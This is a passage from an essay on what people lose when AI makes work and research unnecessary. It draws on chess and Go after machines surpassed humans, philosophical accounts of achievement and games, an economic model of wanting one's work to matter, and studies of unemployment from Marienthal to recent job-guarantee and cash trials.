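A reader's comment under Smith's essay raises the serious objection that people everywhere get respect from being good at something scarce, whereas Smith had treated the loss of status as a problem for a few exceptional people. The reader's father was an anonymous employee of a failing company, but he was also the local authority on birds, which apps can now identify. When his children took him, old and ill, to a nature reserve, several strangers came over and asked respectfully whether he was the man they had heard of.

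The birdwatcher matters more than Perelman for social cohesion because, like the neighbour who understands boilers, he gave strangers a reason to speak to him. A society probably needs many people like him more than it needs heroes.

### Chess after Deep Blue

The best support for Smith's view comes from chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years a program on an ordinary computer could beat anyone. Klowden and Tao (2026) note in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that people used to consider chess a good measure of intelligence, but largely stopped once programs could outplay the masters.

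People kept playing chess after computers surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, announced in 2025 that it had 200 million members, about twice as many as at the end of 2022. That figure counts accounts, many of them idle, and the growth owed a lot to the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Still, millions of people have taken up chess even though their phones play it far better than they ever will.

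Audiences also prefer to watch people. Chess programs play each other online at a level no human can reach, but few people follow the games. Machines have made human chess easier to watch, because broadcasts show a program's evaluation of each position and a beginner can see at once when a grandmaster blunders. In 2025 the Esports World Cup in Riyadh added chess, with a prize fund of $1.5 million.

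Making a living from chess is much harder. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of 2.5 million dollars, less than the 3 million that Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for in 1990, even before allowing for inflation. Probably only a few dozen players can live comfortably on prizes, and many others depend on coaching or streaming. Barak wrote this year that chess "is actually thriving", while Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, called the comparison "small comfort" and noted that chess tutors struggle to earn a living. Both are right, since chess is doing well as a pastime but supports few careers. It also supported few before 1997, so machines are not obviously to blame.

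Chess programs have damaged trust between players. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted having cheated online when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board, and nobody has proved that he did. In 2024 the organisers of the Spanish team championship expelled another grandmaster, Kirill Shevchenko, after finding a phone hidden in the toilets and linking it to him. Major tournaments now search players with scanners, and chess websites check games for moves that match a program's too closely, so honest players live under suspicion too.

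Competition between people has nearly disappeared where the rules allow machines. Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may consult programs, and almost all games between the leading players now end in draws. Other players have changed the game to keep people thinking. In freestyle chess, which Carlsen promotes, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so nobody can rely on openings learned from a program. These players decided which part of chess they valued and rewrote the rules to protect it, which is close to what Braverman recommends.

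### Go after AlphaGo

The South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He later said he could no longer enjoy the game. Lee had also been in a long dispute with the Korean players' association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason for retiring.

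Younger players reacted differently. Shin Jin-seo, who was 15 when AlphaGo won, trained with similar programs and became the best player in the world. People who grow up with a stronger machine may not feel they have lost anything. If so, today's grieving mathematicians are a poor guide to how their successors will feel.

The best evidence on the quality of play comes from *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how likely each move was to lead to a win compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves improved.

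The study's weakness is that a program scored human moves by its own standard, so players who memorised the openings it rated highest would score well without understanding them. But memory alone does not explain why players tried more new moves. Many seem to have used ideas from the machines in their own games, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that mathematicians will do the same with machine proofs.

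Better play has not made Go more popular everywhere. Japan had been losing players for decades before AlphaGo, and the decline has continued. But in 2025, nine years after machines overtook the best human players, people still cared enough about which human wins to quarrel seriously over it. That January, China's Ke Jie lost the final of the LG Cup, a major international tournament, after a dispute over penalties for where he had put captured stones. China's Go association refused to accept the result and barred foreign players from its domestic leagues. Around the same time, it banned a young professional, Qin Siyue, for eight years for using a program during a championship game.

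### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Games such as Go don't have to produce anything useful. Lee Sedol's audience wanted to watch him play, so they lost nothing when a program became stronger than he was. But society funds and honours research partly for its findings, and someone who prefers to watch human sprinters has no reason to prefer a cancer cure found by a human to one found by a machine.

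Each game of chess is also a new contest whose winner nobody knows in advance, however strong the programs are, whereas a theorem, once proved, stays proved. Mathematicians could hold contests without computers, as school pupils do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but these last hours, while research takes years. An organiser can search a chess player for phones before a game, but nobody can keep a mathematician away from AI for five years, so readers would have to take the mathematician's word that a proof was unaided.

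The Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne decided on his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing" (quoted in *Knowledge Collapse*, Boston Review, 2026). People still play chess and Go now that machines play better, which suggests that they would also keep doing mathematics for pleasure, but it is much weaker evidence that they could still earn a living from it. As Avigad points out, schools make children learn mathematics from kindergarten onwards, but not chess. Universities employ mathematicians largely to teach future engineers and other professionals. If those students learn to solve their problems with AI, engineering departments may stop paying for the courses.

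It is hard to get paid for understanding alone. Collas lists what pays for it as "Nothing, directly", since grants and posts are awarded for things that people can count. András Juhász of Oxford writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians have often struggled to justify their work to the public and to funding agencies. Litt was cheerful about the library of proofs but is now more cautious. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt still expects human understanding to deepen, but thinks it could plausibly stall if academic mathematics does not adapt.

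Noah Smith is less worried because mathematicians cost little to employ. He estimates that all academic mathematicians in the United States earn a total of 4 to 5 billion dollars a year at most, or around 13 dollars per American. A country that AI had made richer could easily afford that, but governments do not fund everything they can afford. Paying mathematicians to understand machine proofs might save the profession, but it would give very few people a role, since Braverman puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the country at roughly 8,000.

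People have done research without salaries before. Barak notes that states only began paying scientists for pure research in the seventeenth century. The Medici family supported Galileo, Pierre de Fermat worked in the law, and Charles Darwin had private wealth. Aougab would accept the end of mathematics as a career if a universal basic income gave people time to think, write and create their own mathematics.

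In a society without work, everyone could have as much free time for research as Darwin had. But Darwin also had correspondents around the world who sent him specimens and wanted to know what he thought of them. If machines could give better answers, amateurs would have to find people who were interested in their thinking for its own sake.

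## Can effort be worthwhile when it changes nothing?

Someone who proves a theorem that a machine proved last year may learn a great deal and enjoy the work, but the stock of known theorems stays the same. If human work and thought were no longer needed, people could enjoy making an effort as much as they liked, but their effort would make hardly any difference to the result. How bad that would be depends on what makes effort worthwhile. If only results do, people would lose a source of self-respect and much of what they now admire and thank each other for.

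### What makes something an achievement?

The philosopher Gwen Bradford thinks effort can have worth without a useful result. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product. The product needs no value of its own. Being on top of Mount Everest is worth nothing in itself, and getting there by helicopter is hardly an achievement, but climbing there is a great one. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who struggle towards a goal without understanding what they are doing.

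Bradford explains why achievements are good by relying on perfectionism, a theory with roots in Aristotle. It holds that people live well by exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings, such as reason. Bradford adds the will to these capacities. Overcoming a difficulty exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason, so the effort is good whatever it produces. On this account, better machines don't reduce the value of the effort, because climbing a mountain or proving a theorem unaided is as hard as before.

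An obvious objection is that washing clothes on a washboard is difficult too, yet nobody has a reason to start doing it. Bradford answers that people do very similar things, such as baking bread when they could easily buy better. The main reason they don't use washboards is that jobs, obligations and more valuable achievements take priority. But in a society without work, machines would remove many of those priorities. Bradford would then have to say either that using a washboard had become a more reasonable choice, or that raising a family and keeping up friendships would still take up the time.

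Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, objects that the result counts for more than Bradford allows. She adapts an example from Virginia Woolf about two equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to school, has time to write and produces masterpieces. His sister Judith has to do housework, marries against her will, and writes mediocre sonnets in spare moments. If Judith struggled harder, Bradford's theory gives her achievement more essential value than William's, and her achievement would have had less of that value if she had faced fewer obstacles and written better poems. Bradford can say that William's poems have great value of another kind, but this misses what went wrong in Judith's life, which is that she spent most of her effort finding time to write at all and never fully used her talent.

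Hirji's own view is that an achievement tests the limit of some human capacity, and that people can fully express certain capacities only in a good product or in effortless performance. In a society without work, Judith would finally have time to write, and her poems would be no worse if a machine wrote better ones. But a doctor can fully express the capacity to heal only by treating a patient who would not otherwise recover.

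### The achievement gap

Many people now look for achievement in work, which is where machines threaten it first. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) judge an achievement by the value of the output, the person's causal contribution to it, how much time and effort the person committed, and whether the person acted voluntarily. No single criterion is decisive, and a worthless output can still count as an achievement. They argue that automation tends to weaken the first three, and call the lost opportunities for achievement an achievement gap.

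Automation can reduce what people achieve at work even when nobody loses a job. In a warehouse where an algorithm plans the route, workers still fetch the goods but no longer decide anything. People who maintain the machines are like a musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. People who direct machines keep more of the achievement, but not all of it. AlphaGo's designers, for example, did not work out the moves that beat Lee Sedol. Similarly, the young mathematician who was not proud of papers written up from AI proofs had publications without the achievement.

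Danaher and Nyholm suggest four responses and find a weakness in each. Employers could emphasize other goods of work, such as skill, independence and community, but a highly automated workplace has fewer colleagues to form a community with. People could add a human touch, for example by carving patterns on machine-made furniture, but only if customers want it. Workers could take pride in what the whole team produces, but this may mean little to someone with a marginal role. Or people could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art and family projects, until machines leave less room for achievement there too.

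In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) disputes whether automation reduces achievement overall. The paper separates a weak claim, that automation closes off some achievements, from a strong one, that it closes off more than it creates. The strong claim needs evidence about which tasks will disappear and which will replace them, and Danaher and Nyholm do not supply it. Scripter also thinks that the warehouse worker mainly loses autonomy, because fetching parcels was never much of an achievement.

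This reply works well for an economy where people and machines work together. Jin, the medical resident who proved Crouzeix's conjecture with ChatGPT, achieved something that would have been out of reach before. The reply does not help in a post-instrumental condition, where no new task would need a person either. Scripter reports a further argument from Knell and Rüther that full automation would leave people unable even to *try* to produce valuable results at work. For example, nobody can sensibly set out to cure a disease that a machine will cure today anyway.

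Danaher had already considered that longer-term future in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). According to Scripter, Danaher argued that AI could cut people off from discovering truths and from solving moral problems such as poverty, but would leave them art and games. He described one future in which people merge with technology to keep up with the machines, and another in which they give up competing and live for games, often in virtual worlds. He preferred the second. Its advantage is that nobody needs to outperform a machine, but a life of games would have to be good enough.

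### A life made of games

Bernard Suits had defended such a life in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue based on Aesop's fable. The fable's grasshopper sings all summer and starves in winter, while the ants work and survive. Suits took the grasshopper's side. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher describes the book's imaginary world, where anyone who wants a house only has to think of it and mind-reading machines build it.

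Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there because those rules make golf possible. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, Suits observed that adding needless obstacles is irrational everywhere except in games. The player's attitude is essential. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine is not playing. Golfers, by contrast, don't wish they could use their hands, as the philosopher Thomas Hurka put it in the New Statesman (2019).

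Suits's argument about utopia assumes that machines meet every need immediately, so people do only what they value for its own sake. Some will get bored and want to make an effort. Since they could always get the same result without effort, they are choosing an unnecessary obstacle, which is how Suits defines playing a game. *Homo Ludens* (Kontos, 1981), a review of Suits's book, recounts two of his examples. A man takes up carpentry although nobody needs his houses, and a scientist treats a problem like a crossword, without looking up the answer in the computers.

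Suits thought that games would bring friendship and admiration back to his utopia, which otherwise seems to have no place for them because its people lack nothing that others could give them. He thought games would also bring back the joy of winning and the bitterness of losing, which would give artists something to portray. Players do need one another in a practical sense, since a team needs members and a match needs an opponent. A program can replace the opponent, but the history of chess suggests that most players and audiences would still choose people.

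Suits showed at most that *effort* in utopia would take the form of games, not that games would fill people's lives. People also value listening to music and talking with a friend for their own sake, and neither involves an artificial obstacle.

In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka explains how to value effort that changes nothing. He gives each achieved goal one point, plus one point for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose someone reaches a final goal through two intermediate goals, each of which required two smaller ones. The four smallest goals score 1 each, the two intermediate ones 3 each and the final goal 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would score 7, and reaching the final goal by pushing a button would score 1. The score depends on how complex the process is, so a hard game of chess can score as highly as a hard day's farming. Players who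 love the difficulty for its own sake add a further good.

But Hurka also thinks that producing something good makes an activity better in itself. People rightly admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov, even if freeing a country and winning at chess were equally difficult. In a utopia, people could go through the motions of farming or medicine, but they could not feed or cure anyone who would otherwise have gone hungry or stayed ill. Hurka compares this lost good to compassion, which a perfect world would also lack because nobody in it suffers. He does not conclude that such a world would be worse overall, and most people who now go hungry would surely accept the exchange.

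Suits raises the most damaging objection in his own book. The character Skepticus says that this utopia would suit people who are keen on games, but many people are not. The Grasshopper then has a vision in which the inhabitants decide that lives made up of games are hardly worth living. They gradually undo the automation until their tasks are necessary for survival again. The Grasshopper concludes that "most people will not want to spend their lives playing games", because they need to believe they are doing something useful.

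This is a prediction about psychology, and Suits offered no evidence for it. Today's players are a poor test, since most of them also have jobs or families that need them. Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, partly defends Suits by reading him as calling for new games that draw out abilities people have never had reason to use, so utopians would do more than repeat the carpentry and farming of the past. Yorke admits that nobody may know enough about human abilities or game design to invent such games. And if utopians also altered their bodies and minds to fit the games, people today could hardly judge whether utopian lives were worth wanting.

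### Which purposes would survive?

Bostrom takes the problem further than Suits. In *Deep Utopia*, he calls the loss of paid work only a "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture of hobbies, conversation, art and nature could make up for it. "Deep redundancy" comes when effort is pointless even for improving oneself. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book mentions two of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots that keep people fit while they sleep, and brain editing that gives them new skills without study. Parenting might become redundant too. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents who looked after their own child would slightly harm it, because an AI could do better.

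The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that people would still enjoy things with value in themselves, such as good food. Bostrom also expects deeper experiences of beauty, as well as what he calls artificial purpose, meaning challenges that an AI could design for people who want them. These challenges resemble Suits's games and have the same weakness for anyone who wants to be useful.

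Other purposes depend on a particular person. A child's drawing pleases its parents because their child made it, however well a machine can draw. Arena lists two more examples from the book, honouring the traditions of one's elders and what Bostrom calls the "gift of purpose", in which a friend requires you personally to do something. If a friend wants a song that you wrote, no machine can supply it, so the friend gets it only if you make the effort. These cases, like that of the patient who wants a human being at the bedside, are exceptions to the post-instrumental condition.

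The gift of purpose is the most promising of Bostrom's ideas for social cohesion, because it gives people reasons to ask for things and to keep promises. It can also fail in ways that a job does not. If you suspect that your friend asked for a song only to keep you busy, the song loses much of its point. More seriously, an employer will hire a lonely stranger who can do the work, but few people ask a stranger for a song. Purposes that come from relationships would therefore go mostly to people who already have relationships.

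Bostrom also asks whether a meaningful life has to produce anything. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks it does, so lives in a deep utopia would lack something important. Bostrom replies that people could still orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and would have better opportunities to do so than now. His own theory of meaning allows for this. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories or show how to weigh lost meaning against gains in pleasure and beauty. We would need that comparison to judge whether the gains are worth the loss.

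### A model in which people want their work to matter

An economist attempted this kind of weighing in August 2026 on the discussion site LessWrong. *What if people value their work mattering?* presents a small mathematical model in which welfare depends on what people consume and on how much their work matters. The model measures how much work matters by the marginal product of labour, which is how much output would rise with slightly more human work.

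Capital can either run fully automated production or serve as tools for people. Each unit of automated capital produces *A*. Human work follows a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula that multiplies powers of capital and labour. Suppose that there is one unit of capital and one of labour per person, and that capital and labour each have an exponent of ½. If a share *x* of the capital serves as people's tools,

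output = *A*(1 − *x*) + √*x*, and mattering = ½√*x*.

Investors move capital to wherever it earns more. They stop when one more unit of tools adds as much output as a unit of automated capital, that is, when 1/(2√*x*) = *A*. So √*x* = 1/(2*A*), and for *A* of at least 0.5,

output = *A* + 1/(4*A*), and mattering = 1/(4*A*).

Below 0.5, automation is not worth using and people have all the capital.

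Everyone in the model receives an equal share of output, so consumption *c* equals output per person. How welfare changes depends on how easily more consumption makes up for less mattering, *m*, and vice versa. The elasticity of substitution measures this. With equal weights on *c* and *m*, welfare is ((√*c* + √*m*)/2)² if the elasticity is 2, and 2/(1/*c* + 1/*m*) if it is 0.5.

| *A* | Capital that serves as people's tools | Output per person | Mattering | Welfare, elasticity 2 | Welfare, elasticity 0.5 |
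|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 6% | 2.13 | 0.125 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 10.03 | 0.025 | 2.76 | 0.05 |

With an elasticity of 2, welfare dips and then rises well above its starting point, because great wealth makes up for work that hardly matters. With an elasticity of 0.5, welfare falls steadily, even though output grows tenfold and everyone gets an equal share.

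Welfare falls at first in both cases because capital earns the same in both uses when automation begins. Moving a little of it therefore hardly changes output but leaves people with fewer tools. If *A* rises from 0.5 to 0.55, output grows by less than half a percent and mattering falls by 9%.

A middling level of automation is best when wealth is a poor substitute for mattering but people care much more about wealth. If the elasticity is 0.5 and consumption has 95% of the weight, welfare is 0.95 at *A* = 0.5, peaks at about 1.18 near *A* = 2, and drops to 0.48 at *A* = 10. The economist would then want AI to advance to about *A* = 2 and no further.

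Redistribution cannot repair the loss, because the model already assumes perfect equality and people still lose. A wage subsidy would not help either, because it raises workers' pay but not what their work adds to output, and in the model work matters only through what it adds. Investors ignore the effect of their choices on how much other people's work matters, so they automate too much.

But this reasoning supports limiting how people use AI more than it supports limiting what AI can do. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, welfare is 0.67 without automation and 0.05 at *A* = 10. If a government at *A* = 10 reserved 80% of capital for human work, output would be 2.89, mattering 0.45 and welfare 0.77. People would be better off than if the powerful machines had never existed, though the society would give up 71% of what it could produce. To enforce this rule, the government would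 have to control investment throughout the economy.

### What the model leaves out

The model holds the productivity of human work fixed, although AI can also make people more productive. The economist says AI still complements their own labour, since Claude helped with the algebra. If AI multiplies what people produce with given tools by *B*, the same calculation gives mattering of *B*²/(4*A*). To keep mattering constant, human productivity would then have to grow by only 41% each time *A* doubled. This is a mathematical version of Scripter's objection, and neither holds if people eventually have nothing to add.

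Marginal product is also a doubtful measure of whether people feel that their work matters. It is far higher in rich countries, where workers have better tools, than in poor ones, but Stevenson found that a sense of purpose is more common in poor countries. Even if religion explains that difference, the comparison doesn't support using marginal product as the measure.

The economist acknowledges that people can matter outside paid work and even outside production, but the model contains no children, friends or sick relatives. Simmel's test for whether a tie is personal is whether the person could be replaced. By that test, these ties are personal and a job mostly is not, since an equally skilled replacement would have the same marginal product. The model therefore measures the impersonal kind of usefulness that links strangers in a market. If people could still matter deeply at home, they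 might tolerate losing this usefulness more easily, although their ties to strangers could still weaken. That greater tolerance would make the elasticity higher than a model without families implies.

### Would anyone ban a cure?

A reader of the post asked its author to imagine the reverse situation, in which AIs were already solving every problem in a field. Would anyone want to ban them so that people had to turn to human experts, who would charge more and leave some problems unsolved? In medicine, this would mean banning a cure so that doctors felt needed, and hardly anyone would support it. One defender of the post conceded that such a ban would be hard to justify in a single field, but was concerned for grandchildren born into a world with no interesting problems left anywhere, if they still needed meaningful work.

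The concession weakens the case for limiting automation in general, because a general limit consists of limits in particular fields, each with its own patients or customers. A supporter could answer that losing the last field to automation would hurt people much more than losing the first, so reserving a few for humans would be enough. The sensible choice would then be fields where worse results harm nobody, such as pure mathematics without applications. But people in those fields would still lack the good that Hurka thought was missing from utopia, since their work would not feed or cure anyone.

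Doing something the hard way can also burden people who gain nothing from it. Climbers who refuse a helicopter make only their own journey harder. If a hospital refuses a better machine so that its doctors have a purpose, its patients bear the risk, and a patient who found out would have good reason to trust those doctors less. A group of volunteers could avoid this problem by agreeing to grow their own food or nurse one another without machines, while leaving everyone else free to use them. Each member would then matter to the others, but only as long as the others chose to stay.

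## What do people lose, besides income, when they stop working?

Volunteers who gave up machines would choose their own tasks, but most people who have stopped working had less choice. Social scientists have studied them for over ninety years. One of the first studies took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village of 1,486 people that had grown up around a textile factory. The factory closed in stages from July 1929. By early 1932, only about one family in five had anyone in regular work, and most of the others lived on unemployment relief worth about a quarter of normal wages.

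### A village with nothing to do

In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel describe how their team avoided looking like outside observers. The team handed out about 200 pieces of clothing collected in Vienna, ran a free medical clinic and taught a dressmaking course, while taking notes on what they saw and heard. They opened a file on each of the 478 families, recorded 62 life histories and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day. They also collected records from the village shop, library and clubs.

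Many political activists of the time expected unemployment to make workers rebel. In Marienthal, people withdrew from common life:

| Activity | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper | 1927–30 | −60% |
| Members of the Social Democratic Party | 1927–31 | −33% |
| Members of the athletic club | 1927–31 | −52% |
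| Members of the glee club | 1927–31 | −62% |
| Members of the cycling club | 1927–31 | 0% |
| Members of the cremation society | 1927–31 | +19% |

Fees do not explain why the library lost readers and the clubs lost members. The library had stopped charging and acquired more books, and the clubs asked unemployed members for only a nominal amount. The glee club is a special case because many of its members were office staff who left when the factory closed. The cycling club and the cremation society probably kept up their membership because they helped members with insurance and funeral costs.

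The unemployed men lost track of time. Watching the main street from a window, the researchers saw 39 of 68 men stop three or more times as they walked past, but only 3 of 32 women. One man could say of the end of his morning only that "in the meantime midday comes around". Many of the women had worked in the factory too, but they still had households to run, and their days kept a definite order. Many still wanted to go back, and not only for the wages. A 29-year-old woman said that "one isn't really alive" when stuck at home alone.

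Social cohesion held up in some ways. Neighbours brought soup for each other's children, and supporters of rival parties quarrelled less. But anonymous reports accusing people of working while drawing relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of those 28 proved unfounded. Some clubs recovered from the first shock. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, although its manager complained that he had to force people to act.

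The study has obvious weaknesses. Lazarsfeld admitted decades later that the team had probably never had good sampling procedures. His own early summary, *An unemployed village* (1932), put 39% of the population in a "broken" group that had given up, whereas the book puts 7% of families there. The book corrects for the fact that the hundred families the team knew best were the neediest in the village.

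Clavey (2019) adds that the research grew out of Austrian Marxism and its debates about the future of the working class. These politics are unlikely to explain the main finding, because Marxists did not hope to see a resigned village.

### Is it the job or the money?

Jahoda later developed a general theory of what work provides. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, set it out along with the main objection to it. Pay is the manifest benefit of a job, the one people take it for. Jahoda argued that a job also has five latent benefits, which nobody need intend:

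- a structure for the day
- contact with other people
- a purpose shared with others
- status and identity
- regular activity

On this theory, unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these benefits, so replacing their wages would leave most of the harm in place.

The psychologist David Fryer argued in 1986 that lack of money causes most of the harm of unemployment. Without money, people cannot plan or act on their decisions, and the loss of control makes them distressed and passive. If Fryer is right, the effects of unemployment are a poor guide to how people would fare without work in a society where machines make everyone rich.

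The figures from Marienthal fit Fryer's argument quite well. Families that still had plans and hopes averaged 34 schillings a month per adult, counting children as fractions of an adult. Resigned families averaged 30, families in despair 25 and apathetic families 19. Attitude may explain some of the difference in income, since energetic people found more odd jobs, but the relief rules fixed most incomes. The figures fit less well with the idea that idleness alone demoralized people, because hardly anyone in any group had a job.

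Creed and Macintyre compared the two theories directly in an Australian study and found that each explained part of how unemployed people felt. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they cannot rule out that being unhappy made people rate their finances and daily lives worse.

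### What happens after a plant closes?

People who are ill or drink heavily are more likely to lose their jobs, so comparing unemployed people with employed ones exaggerates the harm of unemployment. Plant closures reduce this problem because everyone at the plant loses their job, healthy or not. Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen used closures in Denmark to estimate how job loss affects death rates. According to Chan and colleagues, the Danish study found that mortality was 79% higher than normal in the year people lost their jobs, and still 11% higher twenty years later. Job loss also raised the risk of suicide, and of death or hospital treatment from traffic accidents, mental illness and alcohol-related disease.

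Denmark has a strong welfare state, so destitution probably does not explain the whole effect. But money does make a difference. In another study in the review, job loss through plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who had better public support. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe. Different attitudes to work could explain some of this gap, but studies within the United States also found that unemployment raised suicide rates less in states with more generous benefits.

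Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but some research finds that their average mood over the day is about the same, because they spend more time on leisure and many people don't enjoy working. A society without work could likewise be full of people who enjoy most of their days but think their lives are going badly.

### People who can afford to stop

Lottery winners receive money without losing a job, so they help separate income from work. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues discuss, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working. The average prize, in 2026 dollars, ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one American study.

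The smaller prizes are weak evidence, because $400,000 spread over thirty years is about $13,000 a year, and few people could retire on that. The large prizes are better evidence. In the American study, winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million, or more than $170,000 a year over the same period. They can hardly have needed their wages, although many of them may have won much less than the average. People whose work was central to their identity, or whose jobs were rewarding, were the most likely to keep working, and older winners were more likely to retire. Many Swedish winners used the money to take unpaid leave or shorten their hours, apparently because they wanted to work less but keep their jobs.

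The best evidence for optimism comes from retired people. In large American surveys, over 90% say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that the wellbeing of about 70% barely changed, while about 25% felt worse for a time and then recovered. The remaining 5% or so, many of whom had left stressful or unhappy jobs, felt steadily better. The study found no group whose wellbeing fell for good, but it included only people who were still alive about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some who did badly.

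Between 20% and 30% of retired people say they were forced out, for example by illness, redundancy or the need to care for someone. They report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire, even after researchers allow for differences in earlier health and income. Such adjustments are never complete, since declining health can both make someone feel forced out and make them feel worse later. Still, studies of mothers show a similar pattern. In one, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than those who worked mainly for the money and would have preferred to be at home.

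If machines made human work unnecessary, hardly anyone would stop by choice. Employers would dismiss people or never hire them. A government could restore some choice, for instance by letting people reduce their hours gradually, but it could not make them needed again.

Retirement also causes a loss that people may not notice. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different pension rules and found that early retirement causes a marked drop in memory and other mental abilities. Researchers later confirmed the effect within the United States and Britain. Such a decline could make a public that no longer works less able to keep a close watch on its machines, even with plenty of free time.

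### Do people without jobs see less of others?

Chan and colleagues conclude that social connectedness is not an independent benefit of work. European surveys show that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and some are more sociable than people with jobs. They do take less part in clubs and organisations and go out less when it costs money, but this seems to be largely because they are poor. Some also avoid company because they expect others to look down on them. On this evidence, joblessness reduces participation mainly by making people poor and lowering their standing, and much less by taking away a place to meet.

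This suggests that if machines replaced work and provided everyone with a comfortable income, and nobody lost standing for not having a job, people would take part in social life about as much as they do now.

Marienthal does not fit this conclusion perfectly, because club membership fell there even though the fees were nominal. But poverty can keep people at home in other ways. Some families there could not afford to mend their shoes, and a woman who was reading less than before said that "we have other problems these days".

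A bigger difficulty is that the surveys mainly measure how often people meet and collect less information about whom they meet. Ties to friends and relatives seem to depend least on practical need. But workplaces also bring together people who would never have chosen each other, and Chan and colleagues cite research in which unemployed people socialised mostly with others who had no job. Someone who loses a job could therefore spend more time with other people but meet fewer from different backgrounds. Trust between strangers could then decline even if people were rarely lonely.

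### Can anything replace a job?

Volunteering resembles a job in that it takes place at fixed times, with other people and for a common purpose. In studies of older adults, volunteers had better health, more satisfaction with life and a stronger sense of purpose. The benefits appeared at about one hour a week and increased little beyond two. However, most of this research followed people who chose whether to volunteer, and healthy, sociable people are more likely to do so, so volunteering may not have caused all of these differences.

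The benefits were also larger for volunteers who felt appreciated. A charity that had machines to cook its meals and drive its patients might still welcome volunteers, but it would have less reason to thank them.

A job guarantee comes closer to replacing the work itself. The Austrian employment service ran one from October 2020 to March 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, the town that now includes Marienthal. It offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least a year, and to some who were close to that point. After about eight weeks of training, most participants joined a social enterprise that carried out projects for the town, and some took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. All earned at least the collectively agreed minimum wage, and nobody who completed the training turned down a job.

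Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the scheme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They compared the two groups while one was working and the other was still waiting. They also compared participants with similar unemployed people in other towns, and the whole town with a weighted average of similar towns.

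*Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing, Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (Lehner and Kasy, 2025) reports that participants in a job guarantee gained on all of Jahoda's latent benefits as well as in income and security, and that most of these gains lasted into later years. Participants also had more people they could rely on. Long-term unemployment nearly disappeared from the town, and the scheme does not seem to have destroyed other jobs.

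However, the early comparison found no effect on trust, altruism or willingness to return favours. Kasy and Lehner had expected this, because such attitudes rarely change in a few months, and they treated the result as a check on their method. The result still matters for social cohesion, because a job quickly gave people contacts and recognition without making them more trusting. If work does build trust between strangers, it probably does so over years, and trust might take just as long to fade after work disappeared.

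People waiting for their turn already felt better, and more included, than similar people in other towns. They were about a month from starting work, so most had probably begun the training, but they were not yet earning the wage. The prospect of a job may have restored some of their standing.

The scheme raised incomes as well as providing work, so it cannot settle the dispute between Jahoda and Fryer. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues came closer with an experiment published in 2022. In refugee camps in Bangladesh, they gave some Rohingya people paid work and others about the same amount of money without work. The paid work improved mental wellbeing considerably more than the money alone did. People in a refugee camp have unusually few other things to do, so the advantage of a job might be smaller in a rich town with clubs and sports grounds.

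Cash alone has had mixed results in rich countries. The non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less and spent most of the extra time on leisure. They were less stressed and in better mental health in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. They also gave more money to friends and relatives. In a smaller German trial, people who received €1,200 a month kept working about as much as before and were more satisfied with their lives.

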